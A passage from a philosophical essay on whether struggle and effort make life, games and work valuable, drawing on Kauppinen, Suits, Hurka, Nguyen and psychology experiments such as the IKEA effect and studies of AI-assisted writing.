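| Noble Failure | Falls | Joan founds a clinic for the poor in Africa, soldiers destroy it, and she ends up in a low-paid job treating refugees | 2 |
| Sheer Luck | Rises | James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after a drug deal goes wrong and spends a decade partying | 3 |
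| Deterioration | Falls | Harry, a rich idler, loses his allowance and becomes a night janitor | 4 |

Kauppinen ranks Joan above James although her life gets worse and his gets better. He concludes that the order of good and bad times matters little, if at all. But his examples don't show that the connections between the parts of a life matter, because Maria and Joan do valuable medical work while James and Harry mostly go to parties. Anyone who thinks medicine worthwhile would rank the women higher, even if nothing they did built on what they had done before.

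His example of a lecturer in American history is a better test. The lecturer moves from one temporary post to the next. He teaches well every year, but after seven years he feels that his life is going nowhere. Kauppinen thinks this feeling is appropriate, and would be even if a pill made the lecturer forget each year as it ended. In another version, the lecturer becomes a nurse and then a business reporter, and takes nothing from one job to the next. Kauppinen says both lives lack coherence. A life is more coherent the more a person's earlier activities help her choose better goals later, pursue them more skilfully or reach them. Some of the lecturer's gloom may come from his insecure contracts. But if seven years of teaching had not made him a better teacher, he would have missed something even in a permanent post. The baker's Saturdays likewise add more to his life if last year's failures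 helped him bake this year's loaves.

If later activity can redeem earlier effort, then past effort can be a reason to carry on, which economists usually regard as a mistake. Kauppinen agrees with them that a man who has paid $1,000 for a car that has broken down shouldn't spend $1,500 on repairs when he could buy another of the same kind for $600. But he thinks a woman who has studied philosophy for twelve years may reasonably choose a job in philosophy over a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, so as not to waste those years. That is plausible if the two lives are nearly as good as each other, but it would be bad advice to a woman who stays in a miserable marriage so that the first ten years won't have been for nothing. Leaving need not waste those years, since Kauppinen also allows that what she learned from one marriage can help make the next one better.

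### Lives without a story

In *Against Narrativity*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson attacks two popular claims: that people naturally experience their lives as stories, and that they have to do so to live well. He has "absolutely no sense" of his own life as a narrative. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up to meet him, but doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now. He denies that people like him are worse at love or loyalty, and cites the French essayist Montaigne, who had a terrible memory and a gift for friendship.

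This is a good objection to philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor, who think that people need to see their lives as quests. It barely weakens Kauppinen's view, because coherence in his sense depends on what a person's past has done for her, not on what she tells herself about it. Strawson says that his past has shaped him, and compares this to the way musicians improve through practice sessions they don't recall.

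Velleman's view is more vulnerable. He holds that redeeming a bad decade is good for a person beyond how well he does from day to day. But a man who doesn't feel that the decade happened to him may reasonably ask what he gains by redeeming it.

Setiya raises a different worry in an extract from *Life Is Hard* (2022) published in the magazine Nautilus. Iris Murdoch wrote twenty-six novels in forty-one years, and he considers her first the most successful. Her life had no climax, but it was full of things worth doing. Kauppinen could plausibly say that it would have been slightly more meaningful if her later novels had gained more from the earlier ones. But a simple preference for rising lives would suggest that she would have had a better life if she had written the same novels in reverse order, which is much harder to believe.

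Setiya also warns that people who define their lives by a single enterprise let its outcome define them. He says that projects fail, but that it is a mistake to think of a person as a failure. Kauppinen agrees at least that devoting a whole life to one goal, such as a cure for breast cancer, is risky because everything then depends on reaching it.

### Romanticising hardship

Praise of struggle can easily become praise of hardship. Maria had an alcoholic father and turned down a place at an excellent school to look after her family. Nobody should wish that on a child for the sake of a better life story. If her parents had been well, she could have gone to the school and still had hard problems to solve in the laboratory. Her struggle is admirable largely because of what she did with her abilities, and poverty mostly kept her from using them. Kauppinen himself says that jobs that take a lot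 of effort but little skill, such as cleaning latrines day after day, are far from a model of meaningful work.

His main example, the boycott of segregated buses that Martin Luther King led in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956, is harder to judge. Kauppinen argues that the campaign would have given King's life less meaning if it had been easy, and that activists would have gained less meaning from ending segregation by sending a strongly worded letter. That may be true, but King would surely have preferred to end it with a letter. A campaigner who hoped for stubborn opponents would resemble Aristotle's man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles. Nietzsche's thirst for resistance therefore suits climbers and tennis players much better than people fighting an injustice.

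If the man with shingles learns patience from his illness, he has lost a little less, but he would still be right to take a drug that cured him on the first day. Strawson's claim that people alter their memories whenever they retell them is a further reason for caution. Someone who badly wants his illness to have taught him something may persuade himself that it did.

### When the struggle fails

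On Reginster's reading of Nietzsche, a player who loses has not satisfied her will to power. But a person can overcome a good deal before she fails. Joan, for example, raised the money for her clinic and ran it successfully for a while, which benefited her patients. Kauppinen adds that the catastrophe later helped her look after refugees, which partly redeems it. He also thinks doing one's best is sometimes worthwhile whatever the result, though he believes King's efforts would have been less meaningful if the boycott had failed.

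A struggle that achieves nothing and teaches nothing is a harder case. Suppose a chemist spends the last two years of her life looking for a treatment for her son's rare disease. After she dies, other researchers find that her approach could never have worked. Velleman would have to call her efforts wasted. Wolf could call those years meaningful, because she was doing what she could for someone she loved, and most people would probably agree. They would also call those years tragic, which would make no sense if success had not mattered.

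Suppose another father does the same, but he could have learned in an afternoon that doctors had already tested his idea and found it useless. He may have struggled just as hard and loved his son just as much, and his love still counts for a lot. But much more of his work looks like a waste. If struggle were valuable in itself, his two years of struggle would be worth as much as the chemist's. Her work seems better because she had good reason to think it might succeed.

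It can also take a long time to find out whether a struggle has failed. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) observes that later events can make earlier efforts a waste of energy or show that they "paid off". This can happen after a person's death, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the reception of Van Gogh's paintings.

Velleman and Kauppinen disagree about whether later success can improve the earlier years of a life. Kauppinen thinks Dostoevsky's life was going better during his miserable early years than it would have been if they had led only to bad novels. Velleman thinks success can improve a life as a whole, but not the years that came before it. Both seem partly right. Dostoevsky's bad days were just as bad whatever came of them, but if he wrote a good page on one of them, he was already doing something worthwhile that day.

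### In itself, as a part, or as a price

Struggle doesn't seem to be valuable in itself, because resistance is only a nuisance to someone who has no goal. Sometimes people put up with struggle only to get something else. King would have been glad to succeed without it, and so would the chemist. But the climber would refuse a helicopter to the top of her route, and she would also lose interest in the overhang if it led nowhere. For her, the climb and the arrival form one of Moore's organic unities, and the struggle is part of it.

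Whether struggle is part of what makes an activity worthwhile or only a burden depends largely on the goal. Some goals, such as a child's recovery, should be reached as soon as possible, and any obstacle to them is bad. Others, such as reaching the top of a rock face, are worthwhile mainly because of what it takes to achieve them. A struggle for either kind of goal can have some worth even if it fails, provided the person had good reason to pursue the goal and did so sensibly.

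Whether struggle adds to the value of bread depends on why someone wants it. Hungry people should have it at once, and making it hard to get does them no good. But a baker who isn't hungry is proud of the first loaf that rose partly because of the flat ones he made in his first year. He can enjoy eating a loaf someone gave him, but he can't be proud of it in that way.

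## Games and chosen obstacles

A golfer chooses her difficulties, unlike the baker, who would gladly have skipped the flat loaves. If she only wanted the ball in the hole, she could carry it there and drop it in, but she stands several hundred yards away and hits it with a club. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought this odd choice explained what games are. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defends the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer, against the ant, who worked. Many later writers on games start from the book's definition of a game.

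### Suits's definition

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition, quoted in The Marginalian (2026), has four elements, three of which he names with the word "lusory", from the Latin for play.

| Element | What it is | Golf | 200-metre race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelusory goal | A state of affairs that people could bring about without playing the game | The ball is in the hole | A runner crosses a line before the others |
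| Lusory means | The ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit | Hitting the ball with clubs from where it lies | Running round the bend |
| Constitutive rules | Rules that forbid more efficient means and leave less efficient ones | No carrying the ball | No cutting across the infield |
| Lusory attitude | Accepting the rules because they make the activity possible | She wants to play golf | She wants to race |

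Suits distinguishes the prelusory goal from the lusory goal, which is winning. In golf, the prelusory goal is to get the ball in the hole, which anybody can do without following the rules, but winning a round requires following them. Players still try to be efficient within the rules, for example by taking as few strokes as they can.

The lusory attitude separates players from people who use inefficient methods because they have no choice. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), Thomas Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. The farmer is not playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

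The rules matter just as much. In *The Rules of the Game*, an extract from his book, Suits describes two retired generals who try to play a game without rules. By his definition they cannot, because if neither general denies himself anything, each will remove every obstacle he can, and they are simply fighting.

### Cheats, triflers and professionals

Suits also describes people who only seem to be playing. A cheat pursues the goal but ignores the rules, like a golfer who kicks her ball out of the long grass. A trifler follows the rules but ignores the goal, like a chess player who makes legal moves to form a pretty pattern. A spoilsport, who tips over the board, ignores both. The definition requires players to pursue the goal and follow the rules, so strictly speaking none of these people is playing. That seems harsh on a golfer who nudges her ball once in eighteen holes, since it is more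 natural to say she cheated at one hole of a game she was playing. But the definition does explain why a cheat's low score is worthless to her if she wanted to play well.

Hurka gives a harder case, a professional golfer who plays only for money. In 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall approved a definition of sport as overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them. That definition absurdly implies that Hurka's golfer is not playing golf. On Suits's account he is playing, because he accepts the rules in order to play golf, whatever his reason for wanting to play.

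People don't always play games for their own sake. Hurka limits his defence to players who love the game at least partly for itself, which he thinks includes most players. His example is the baseball player Pete Rose, notorious for how much he would do to win. During the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game anyone had ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

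Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that anyone could define games, since he thought they had only overlapping resemblances. Suits's definition misses some games. In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the examples of make-believe and storytelling games that involve no obstacles, but he keeps the definition as an account of one important kind of play. The definition also covers activities that people seldom call games, such as hiking, and perhaps the baker's work. If he turns down a free loaf so that he can bake, he is choosing a less efficient way to get bread because he values the baking.

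### Why the goal has to be trivial

A farmer who harvests by hand feeds his family, so it is hard to say how much of the worth of his work lies in the work itself. Golf avoids this difficulty because a ball in a hole is no use to anyone. In *Games*, Nguyen (2020) observes that he does not take a ladder to the basketball court after hours and spend the evening passing the ball through the hoop. *The Score* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a fly-fisher called Nicole who always released her trout but still felt bad about bothering them, so she sometimes cut the hook off her fly and tried only to make a fish take it.

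Since the goal of a game has no value of its own, the game's value must come either from the activity or from side effects such as exercise and company. Side effects explain some of that value, but most golfers would not give up golf for a treadmill, even though a treadmill also provides exercise.

### Hurka's argument from difficulty

Hurka gives two reasons why playing games is good in itself:

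1. Difficult activities are, as such, good for their own sake.
2. In a good game, the goal and the rules together make for a difficult activity.
3. So playing a good game is good for its own sake.
4. Someone who plays for love of the game accepts the rules partly because they make it difficult.
5. If something is good, it is a further good to love it for the feature that makes it good.
6. So playing a good game for love of it is good in two ways.

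Premise 2 excludes games like rock, paper, scissors, which Hurka does not think are very good. Premise 5 is an old idea. For example, if another person's happiness is good, being pleased by it is good too, and people call that benevolence. Premise 4 is more doubtful, because players may love the company or the feel of a clean shot more than the challenge. Their play would then have only the value in line 3.

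Most of the argument depends on premise 1. Bradford also accepts it, but she explains difficulty by effort, while Hurka explains it by complexity. Hurka starts from ordinary judgements, such as that building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, which he thinks is largely because it is harder. He also takes Nozick's experience machine to suggest that contact with reality is good. Knowledge is one form of this contact, and achievement, in which people make the world fit their aims, is another.

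He then suggests a way to measure achievements. Each goal a person reaches without relying on luck scores one point, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber reaches her main goal by reaching two intermediate goals, and each of those by reaching two small ones. The four small goals score 1 each, the intermediate goals score 3 each, and the main goal scores 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would total only 7. Hurka says the numbers are artificial, but they illustrate his idea that an achievement is better the more different steps it brings together.

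This idea helps answer the objections to Bradford's view. Scrubbing clothes on a washboard reaches the same small goal again and again, and Hurka doubts that such repetition has much value. A writer who injects himself with capsaicin gains nothing, because the pain is not a step towards the essay. But the measure does not cover raw strength, which matters in weightlifting and boxing. Hurka admits that he cannot say why people value strength in those sports but not in a pie-eating contest.

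### Arriving and pursuing

Aristotle ranked products above the activities that make them. Hurka calls this the classical view of value, on which the good lies in reaching the goal. On the view he calls modern, an activity can need a goal outside itself and still get its value from the pursuit. He finds this view in Karl Marx, who thought people would still want productive work after overcoming scarcity, and in Nietzsche, who cared more that a life should have one organising aim than what the aim was. Games are the clearest case, because reaching their goals produces nothing worth having.

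Setiya's way out of a life of finished projects was to care more about activities with no end point. Hurka thinks activities that do have an end point can also have value in themselves, such as climbing a mountain, which is over once the climber reaches the top.

On Hurka's account, it matters whether the climber reaches the summit, but not what she finds there. If bad luck stops her just below it, her score falls from 17 to 10. Hurka accepts that if Rose's opponents in the 1975 World Series played as well as Rose did, Rose's play was still better in itself because his team won. That is hard to believe when a lucky bounce could decide the contest, and the title may be the only thing the winners have that the losers lack.

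John Tasioulas, who wrote the second half of *Games and the Good*, thinks that play is the main good in games and achievement is secondary. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he argues that success in a game must get its value from something independently good, which is usually play. His view resembles Schlick's. It explains why two bored children are right to enjoy rock, paper, scissors, but less clearly why anyone should give years to chess. The two views seem to explain different things, since play can make an easy game worth playing for an hour, while difficulty helps explain why a hard game is worth practising.

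### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

Reginster's tennis player wants resistance, but she cannot have it unless she cares about winning. Nguyen explains how people manage this by distinguishing the goal of a game, which players aim at while they play, from their purpose, which is their reason for playing. When friends play charades, their goal is to win and their purpose is usually to have fun. A guest so competitive that he makes everybody miserable may win, but he defeats the purpose of playing.

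In achievement play, a person plays to win, either because she wants the victory itself or for what it will bring her. In striving play, she takes on the aim of winning for a while so that she can have the struggle. She chooses the end for the sake of the means, the reverse of what people do in ordinary life. Nguyen points out that the distinction between achievement and striving play is separate from the one between final and instrumental value, and that one person can engage in both kinds of play at once.

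| | For its own sake | For what follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement play** | A sprinter who just wants to win | A poker player who wants the money |
| **Striving play** | A climber who loves working out the moves | A marathon runner who wants to stay healthy |

As evidence that striving play exists, Nguyen describes playing racquetball with his wife when they were evenly matched. He says it would have been reasonable to refuse a professional's offer of lessons for him alone, because the lessons would have spoiled their games. An achievement player, however, should accept the offer. The example is not decisive, because a player who valued only hard-won victories might also refuse.

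His other evidence is what he calls stupid games. In one, everybody wears a paper bag on their head and stumbles around trying to pull off other people's bags. The winner is the last person still wearing one, and the best part is watching how long they take to realise they have won. In Twister, the best part is when everyone falls over. Such games are fun only if the players really try to win, but the fun comes mostly from failing. These games are much better evidence because someone who wanted only to win would miss the point.

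The distinction does not cover every case. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, objects that many players enjoy handling pressure, and that most people feel pressure only when something beyond the game is at stake. Some amateur golfers play for money for this reason. Like strivers, they want the struggle, but they can't have it unless they also care about the result after the game is over.

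### What the struggle is for

Hurka and Nguyen disagree more deeply about why the struggle is worth having. Nguyen accepts that people may strive for many reasons, but he emphasises the beauty they can find in their own activity. A climber can feel the grace of a delicate sequence of moves. She can also feel that her abilities are only just enough for the rock, which Nguyen calls a harmony between self and challenge. Spectators can admire the moves, but only the climber can have this experience.

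Hurka replies that a novice on an easy climb may be just as stretched as an expert on a hard one. If the harmony were what mattered, the novice would already have as much of it as the expert and would have no reason to improve. He adds that players at full stretch have no attention to spare for beauty. When the basketball player Kawhi Leonard took a last-second shot to win a playoff series, he could attend only to the rim and the defender's outstretched hand. Hurka's final objection is that the experience machine could give all these feelings to someone who had never left the tank.

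The objection about the novice is strong, and it also applies to Bradford's view that a schoolchild who struggles through a sum may achieve something as valuable as a mathematician does. The point about attention is weaker, because a climber can pause between moves and a golfer walks between shots. The machine example shows at most that the experience alone is not enough, and Nguyen could reply that what matters is the experience of really climbing.

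Hurka also argues that difficulty can explain why weightlifting and distance running are worth doing, but beauty cannot. This argument relies on the value of physical difficulty, which he had found unclear in 2006. Someone who thinks these sports are worthwhile has good reason to doubt that beauty is the full explanation, but still needs to explain why brute effort should be valuable.

### When a score takes over

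A striving player can put down the aim of winning when the game ends. *The Score* concerns aims that people do not put down. Nguyen defines "value capture" by three conditions:

1. A person's values are rich and subtle, or still developing.
2. She enters a setting, usually an institution, that presents a simplified version of them, often as numbers.
3. The simplified version takes over.

He says this happened to him. He went into philosophy to find out whether beauty was real and whether there was an objective morality. Philosophers have one unofficial list that ranks their departments by prestige and another that ranks their journals. To do well in these rankings, he had to write narrow articles on technical questions. He did this for years, came to hate what he read and wrote, and nearly left the profession.

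Using a measure is not value capture if a person remains in charge of it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes an imaginary student who wants to reform immigration law and considers a law school's rank because a prestigious degree would give her influence, but who would accept a lower rank for better training in activism. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that many real students had stopped making such trade-offs. Before *US News and World Report* ranked American law schools, students often compared what different schools were trying to do, but afterwards most seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Espeland and Sauder drew on online discussions, whose participants may care more about rankings than other applicants do.

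Value capture is a puzzle for subjectivists, because a student who has come to care only about rank really does care about it. Nguyen argues, without relying on objective worth, that people's values suit them better when they adjust them in response to experience, treating boredom and dread as signs of a bad fit. This accounts well for his own misery, but not for someone who thrives on the rankings. Wolf could say that such a person is still missing what makes philosophy worth doing.

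The same thing can happen in a game. Climbers grade each route for difficulty, and many judge themselves by the hardest grade they have managed. The grades helped Nguyen at first, because he would never have refined his movement without a reason to try harder routes. Then he stopped improving, and climbing left him exhausted and full of dread. He remembered a friend, Sherwood, who would reach the top of a route, call his own climbing ugly and repeat the route until it felt beautiful. Nguyen began to climb moderate routes as smoothly as he could, and he enjoyed the sport again.

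If climbing is good because it is difficult, as Hurka thinks, then a route's grade measures what matters, and Nguyen seems to have settled for less. Hurka could answer that climbing a moderate route with complete control is also difficult, because he counts precision as a kind of difficulty and the grade records only how hard the route is to get up. That is a fair answer, but Nguyen changed his aim because the old one no longer gave him what he loved in climbing, not because control was harder.

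Players can quit a game without penalty, as 99% Invisible's *The Score*, an episode about the book, points out, whereas a person who ignores her targets at work may lose her job. Still, Nguyen's climbing shows that a player can forget he is free to change the rules. Similarly, a home baker who posts pictures of his bread could end up baking whatever photographs best, even though nobody requires him to track the likes.

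### Games and useful work

Suits thought that playing games was the highest good because it would be everyone's main occupation in a Utopia where nobody needed anything. But being the main occupation there would not show that games are better than the useful work people did before. Hurka thinks games are one good among many and concedes that they lack something that useful work has.

Hurka compares a campaign that frees a nation from oppression with victory in a chess tournament, and supposes the two are equally complex and difficult. The campaign obviously does more good. He thinks it is also better in itself, as an activity, because achieving a worthwhile goal adds to the value of pursuing it. He borrows an example from the English philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, even after his death, his work was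 better than if the city had perished. For the same reason, Hurka thinks people should admire Tiger Woods and Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela.

This is another case of conditional final value, like the afternoon spent cooking the stew. Most people would probably agree with Hurka about Mandela. Nguyen complains that Hurka ranks games below useful work only because he bases their value on difficulty, which useful work also offers. Nguyen wants to explain their value by something special to games, namely that a designer can shape a struggle to suit the people who take it on. Hurka answers that beauty, the value Nguyen emphasises, is no more special to games than difficulty is, since art has it too.

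Nguyen is right that useful work seldom fits a person's abilities as well as a good game does, and that much of it is monotonous. Hurka compares work and games that are equally demanding, so his comparison does not show that an hour of filing is better in itself than an hour of chess. The filing may still be more important if someone needs it.

If a man who bakes for his household turns down a free loaf and bakes anyway, he keeps the difficulty and his enjoyment of it. He loses only the extra worth his work had when his household needed the bread. That loss is small for a Saturday loaf, but a surgeon could not justify choosing a harder operation for its challenge if that made her patient worse off.

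## What experiments show about effort, reward and pointless work

Philosophers who defend the value of difficulty often point out that people choose it, as when they climb mountains or bake their own bread. Psychologists and economists can test whether people value the effort itself or only what it brings, and investigate why. Their experiments cannot settle whether people are right to value effort, since people can value things that aren't worthwhile. But the findings matter because arguments for the value of effort rest largely on what people choose and admire.

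### Making things and finishing them

People tend to value things more if they made them. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked students to either assemble a plain black storage box or inspect an assembled one, and then bid for it. A random draw set the price, so the students had no reason to bid more or less than the box was worth to them. The researchers also ran three similar experiments.

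| What people bid on | Number of people | Average bids |
|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | 78 cents if they had built it, 48 cents if they had only inspected it |
| Origami | 106 | 23 cents for their own, 5 cents for another beginner's, 27 cents for an expert's |
| Small Lego set | 118 | 84 cents if they had built it, 43 cents if they had built it and taken it apart, 32 cents if it came ready-made |
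| Storage box | 39 | $1.46 if they had finished it, 59 cents if they had stopped two steps short |

The people who folded origami also overestimated what others would pay for it. Another 14 students guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents for their crane, about four times what people had bid for beginners' work.

Students who built a Lego set and took it apart spent longer handling it than those who only built it, but they bid about half as much. So time spent handling the set doesn't explain the higher bids from those who only built it. Norton and colleagues conclude that work makes people value a thing more only if they complete the work. The last experiment, in which some boxes were left unfinished, is weaker evidence for this, because an unfinished box is slightly worse to buy. The samples were also small, and builders' bids for a storage box nearly doubled from one experiment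 to another.

*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) replicated the effect and traced it to people's feeling that the product is theirs.

### Work undone in front of the worker

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) used Lego to set up work similar to that of Taylor's gangs of prisoners, who dug holes and filled them in. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build identical 40-piece figures, offering $2.00 for the first and 11 cents less for each one after that, until the student chose to stop. For half the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the rest, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average, and the second built 7.2.

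In the first group, the students who built fastest also tended to build the most, but in the second group speed and output had no reliable link. Perhaps people who are good with Lego usually enjoy it, and seeing the figures dismantled spoiled that enjoyment.

In another experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of letters for pairs of the letter s, again for less pay for each additional sheet. Students who wrote their names on the sheets, and saw the experimenter look over each one and file it, completed 9.0 sheets on average. The average was 6.8 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and 6.3 when he shredded them. The last two averages are too close to be reliably different, so being ignored put people off about as much as seeing their work destroyed.

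None of this work was useful to the students apart from the pay, which was the same in every group. They seem to have wanted the work to have some point, or at least to be noticed. The experiments do not show which mattered more in the Lego study, where dismantling the figures may also have seemed insulting.

Jesse Chandler and Adam Kapelner made a similar comparison outside the laboratory in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), using about 2,500 online workers who labelled medical images. Workers who were told that they were marking tumour cells for medical researchers labelled more images than those told nothing about the purpose. A third group, told that their labels would be thrown away, labelled as many images as the uninformed workers but did so less carefully. This mostly supports the laboratory findings, although here pointlessness did not reduce the amount of work people did.

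### Rewards and later interest

Psychologists say that people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake, and they usually measure this by what people do when no reward is on offer. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett used this method in 1973 with 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. They promised some of the children a certificate with a ribbon for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the markers out during free play and watched. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 or 18 per cent in the other two groups.

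The children who got a surprise certificate did not lose interest in drawing, so receiving a certificate was not enough to cause the loss. The usual explanation is that children who expected a reward came to see drawing as a way to get it.

Later reviewers disagreed about how general this is. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected rewards such as money or prizes reduced later interest, while praise increased it. Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce combined 145 experiments in 2001 and found a drop mainly when people already liked the task and the reward did not depend closely on how well they did it. They also found that rewards made dull tasks more attractive. Both reviews are consistent with a drop in cases like the children's, so the baker might be less keen on baking if a neighbour paid him for his Saturday loaves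 and then stopped.

### Avoiding effort and prizing it

Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, bring together two bodies of research that seem to conflict. When two options offer the same reward, people and other animals usually learn to choose the easier one, and people will accept a smaller reward to avoid work. Yet people also value some things more because they worked for them, and a few seek out hard work. Inzlicht and his colleagues separate two ways in which effort could add value:

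- **Effort could make the result worth more.** If a good result would be worth 10 and the effort adds 30 per cent, the result is worth 13. A bad result also becomes worse, so a loss of 10 becomes a loss of 13.
- **Effort could be rewarding itself.** A person would then get this benefit, minus the cost of the effort, whether or not she succeeded.

People might value effort for its own sake, or effort might only make them value its results more. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence that effort adds value to its results. This fits well with an experiment in which people built fewer Lego models when the finished ones were taken apart in front of them.

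Effort affects value differently depending on whether it is still to come or already done. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, asked 91 people to choose between money and a mug that required climbing between 45 and 270 stairs. Some only imagined this, while others had climbed 270 steps on a machine and might receive what they chose. In the real version, people valued the mug less the more stairs they still had to climb for it, and more the more stairs they were told they had already climbed. But everyone in the real version had climbed the same 270 steps, so the mug's value rose with the number they were told, not with their actual effort. People also varied considerably, and for some a little effort added value while a lot reduced it.

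In 2024, researchers at Radboud University combined 170 studies of mental effort, with 4,670 participants, and found that people generally felt worse the harder they had to think. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Yes, thinking can make your brain 'hurt'* (2024) quotes one of them, Erik Bijleveld, who thinks that people do Sudoku puzzles and play chess mainly for the reward and not because they enjoy it so much. He may be right about the enjoyment, but the reward of a Sudoku is mostly having worked it out, so a person could dislike much of the thinking and still want to solve the puzzle herself.

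In five studies with 2,338 people, *Because it is fun!* (2026) found no general tendency to regard effort as unpleasant. This is compatible with the Radboud result, since people's beliefs about effort in general can differ from how they feel during a particular task. A Neuroscience News article by a co-author of a 2026 review suggests that people avoid only wasted effort. That fits the experiments with Lego figures and shredded sheets, but not the many experiments in which people choose the easier of two ways to get the same reward, unless people regard any unnecessary effort as wasted.

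The newest work is about meaning instead of pleasure. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, a preprint by Aidan Campbell, Joanne Chung and Michael Inzlicht, reports five studies with 3,323 people and argues that there are stable differences in how much meaning people find in effort. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, people who score high on the researchers' questionnaire tend to be more satisfied employees and better students. The researchers also found that people consider harder tasks more meaningful, up to a point, but seem to dislike tasks they are bound to fail. Agreeing with the questionnaire item that working hard "rarely makes a difference" lowers a person's score, so a high score may partly reflect a life in which hard work has usually made a difference.

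### Work done with the help of AI

Researchers can use AI systems that write text to remove much of the effort from a task while still producing the result. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did tasks such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, either alone or with an AI system, and then did a different task alone. Using AI improved the first piece of work but not the second. When people who had used AI moved on to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11 per cent and their boredom rose by about 20 per cent. Both changed much less among people who worked alone throughout.

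The drop came when the help stopped, so this doesn't show that working with AI is dull. The second task may have seemed tedious compared with the easy one before it. People who switch between aided and unaided work may still come to like the unaided part less.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write short essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. After the first session, 16 of the 18 who had worked without tools said the essay was entirely their own, compared with about half of the ChatGPT users. Fifteen of the ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups. The groups were small, and some people may have used ChatGPT much more than others. But if Sarstedt and his colleagues are right that people value what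 they make because it feels like theirs, the ChatGPT users probably cared less about their essays.

### Does the psychology debunk the value?

A critic could use these findings against anyone who thinks that effort has final value:

1. People value effort because of some psychological process, such as the need to justify a cost they have already paid.
2. That process would lead them to value effort whether or not it had final value.
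3. If a process would produce an attitude whether or not the attitude was correct, the attitude is no evidence that it is correct.
4. So the fact that people value effort is no evidence that effort has final value.

Even if this argument succeeds, effort may still have final value, but defenders of that view could no longer support it by pointing out that people admire effort. The argument's strength depends on which process is at work.

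**Justifying the effort.** People who have worked hard for something may persuade themselves that it was worth the trouble. This fits premise 2 well and explains why good pay weakens the effect, since well-paid people already have a reason for doing the work. It also fits the finding that origami folders overestimated what others would pay for their origami. But it cannot easily explain why people choose effort in advance. Inzlicht and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more to a charity when fundraising involved a five-mile run than when it involved a picnic. This explanation also cannot account for why readers think Bradford's unlucky novelist Jones achieved more than Smith, since the readers did none of the work. Rats also value food more after working hard for it, and they are unlikely to be justifying their effort. A simpler explanation is that food seems better to a tired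 and hungry animal.

**Signalling competence.** In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, Mochon, Norton and Ariely argue that people value what they make because it shows, to themselves and others, that they are capable. This explanation gives little reason to think they are mistaken. Someone who treasures a box because building it shows that she can build things values an ability, and Hirji thinks that abilities are what usually make difficult activities good. There would be more reason for doubt if people cared only about looking capable, but a plain storage box gives them little to boast about.

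People may learn to find hard work rewarding because it often brings rewards. Rats that have had to press a lever hard for food later keep running down a runway for longer, and students rewarded for difficult tasks later work harder at unrelated ones. In *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025), 194 people did a mental task for rewards and then another task without them. Those whose rewards had depended on effort showed more activity in the muscle that produces a smile after working on the second task.

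This process would operate even if effort had no final value, so premise 2 holds. But people come to love many good things in the same way. A girl whose parents bribe her with sweets to practise the piano may end up loving music, and the bribes don't show that music isn't worth loving. The test is whether she can find something good in it when the sweets stop. Effort on its own does badly on this test. People work less when someone dismantles what they build, and nobody admires a writer for injecting himself with capsaicin.

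In *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts*, Winkielman and Jasko (2026) argue that people value effort to the extent that it helps them reach a goal and is neither too much nor too little for it. They also allow that an effortful activity can have value of its own. Their account fits most of these results. The experiments therefore count against the idea that exertion is good whatever it is for, which casts some doubt on Bradford's claim about the will. They fit much better with the view that effort has conditional final value, as part of doing something that has a point.

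People give more when a fundraiser is gruelling, but Inzlicht and colleagues report that they are less willing to take part in one if they can see an effortless way to raise money for the same cause. If people react similarly to other kinds of work, the baker might enjoy his Saturdays less once the free loaf arrived, even if he still had good reasons to bake.

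## A world in which nothing needs doing

Philosophers have imagined worlds in which people get everything they now work for without effort, and have asked what anyone would do there. The answer depends on what "without effort" means, because the phrase can describe three situations. A person may get what he wants without doing anything towards it, as when a baker wakes up to find a free loaf on his doorstep. He may do the work himself but find it easy, either because he has become very good at baking or because he owns a machine that does everything at the push of a button. Or he may choose a hard way when an easy one exists, as when he leaves the loaf on the step and bakes his own.

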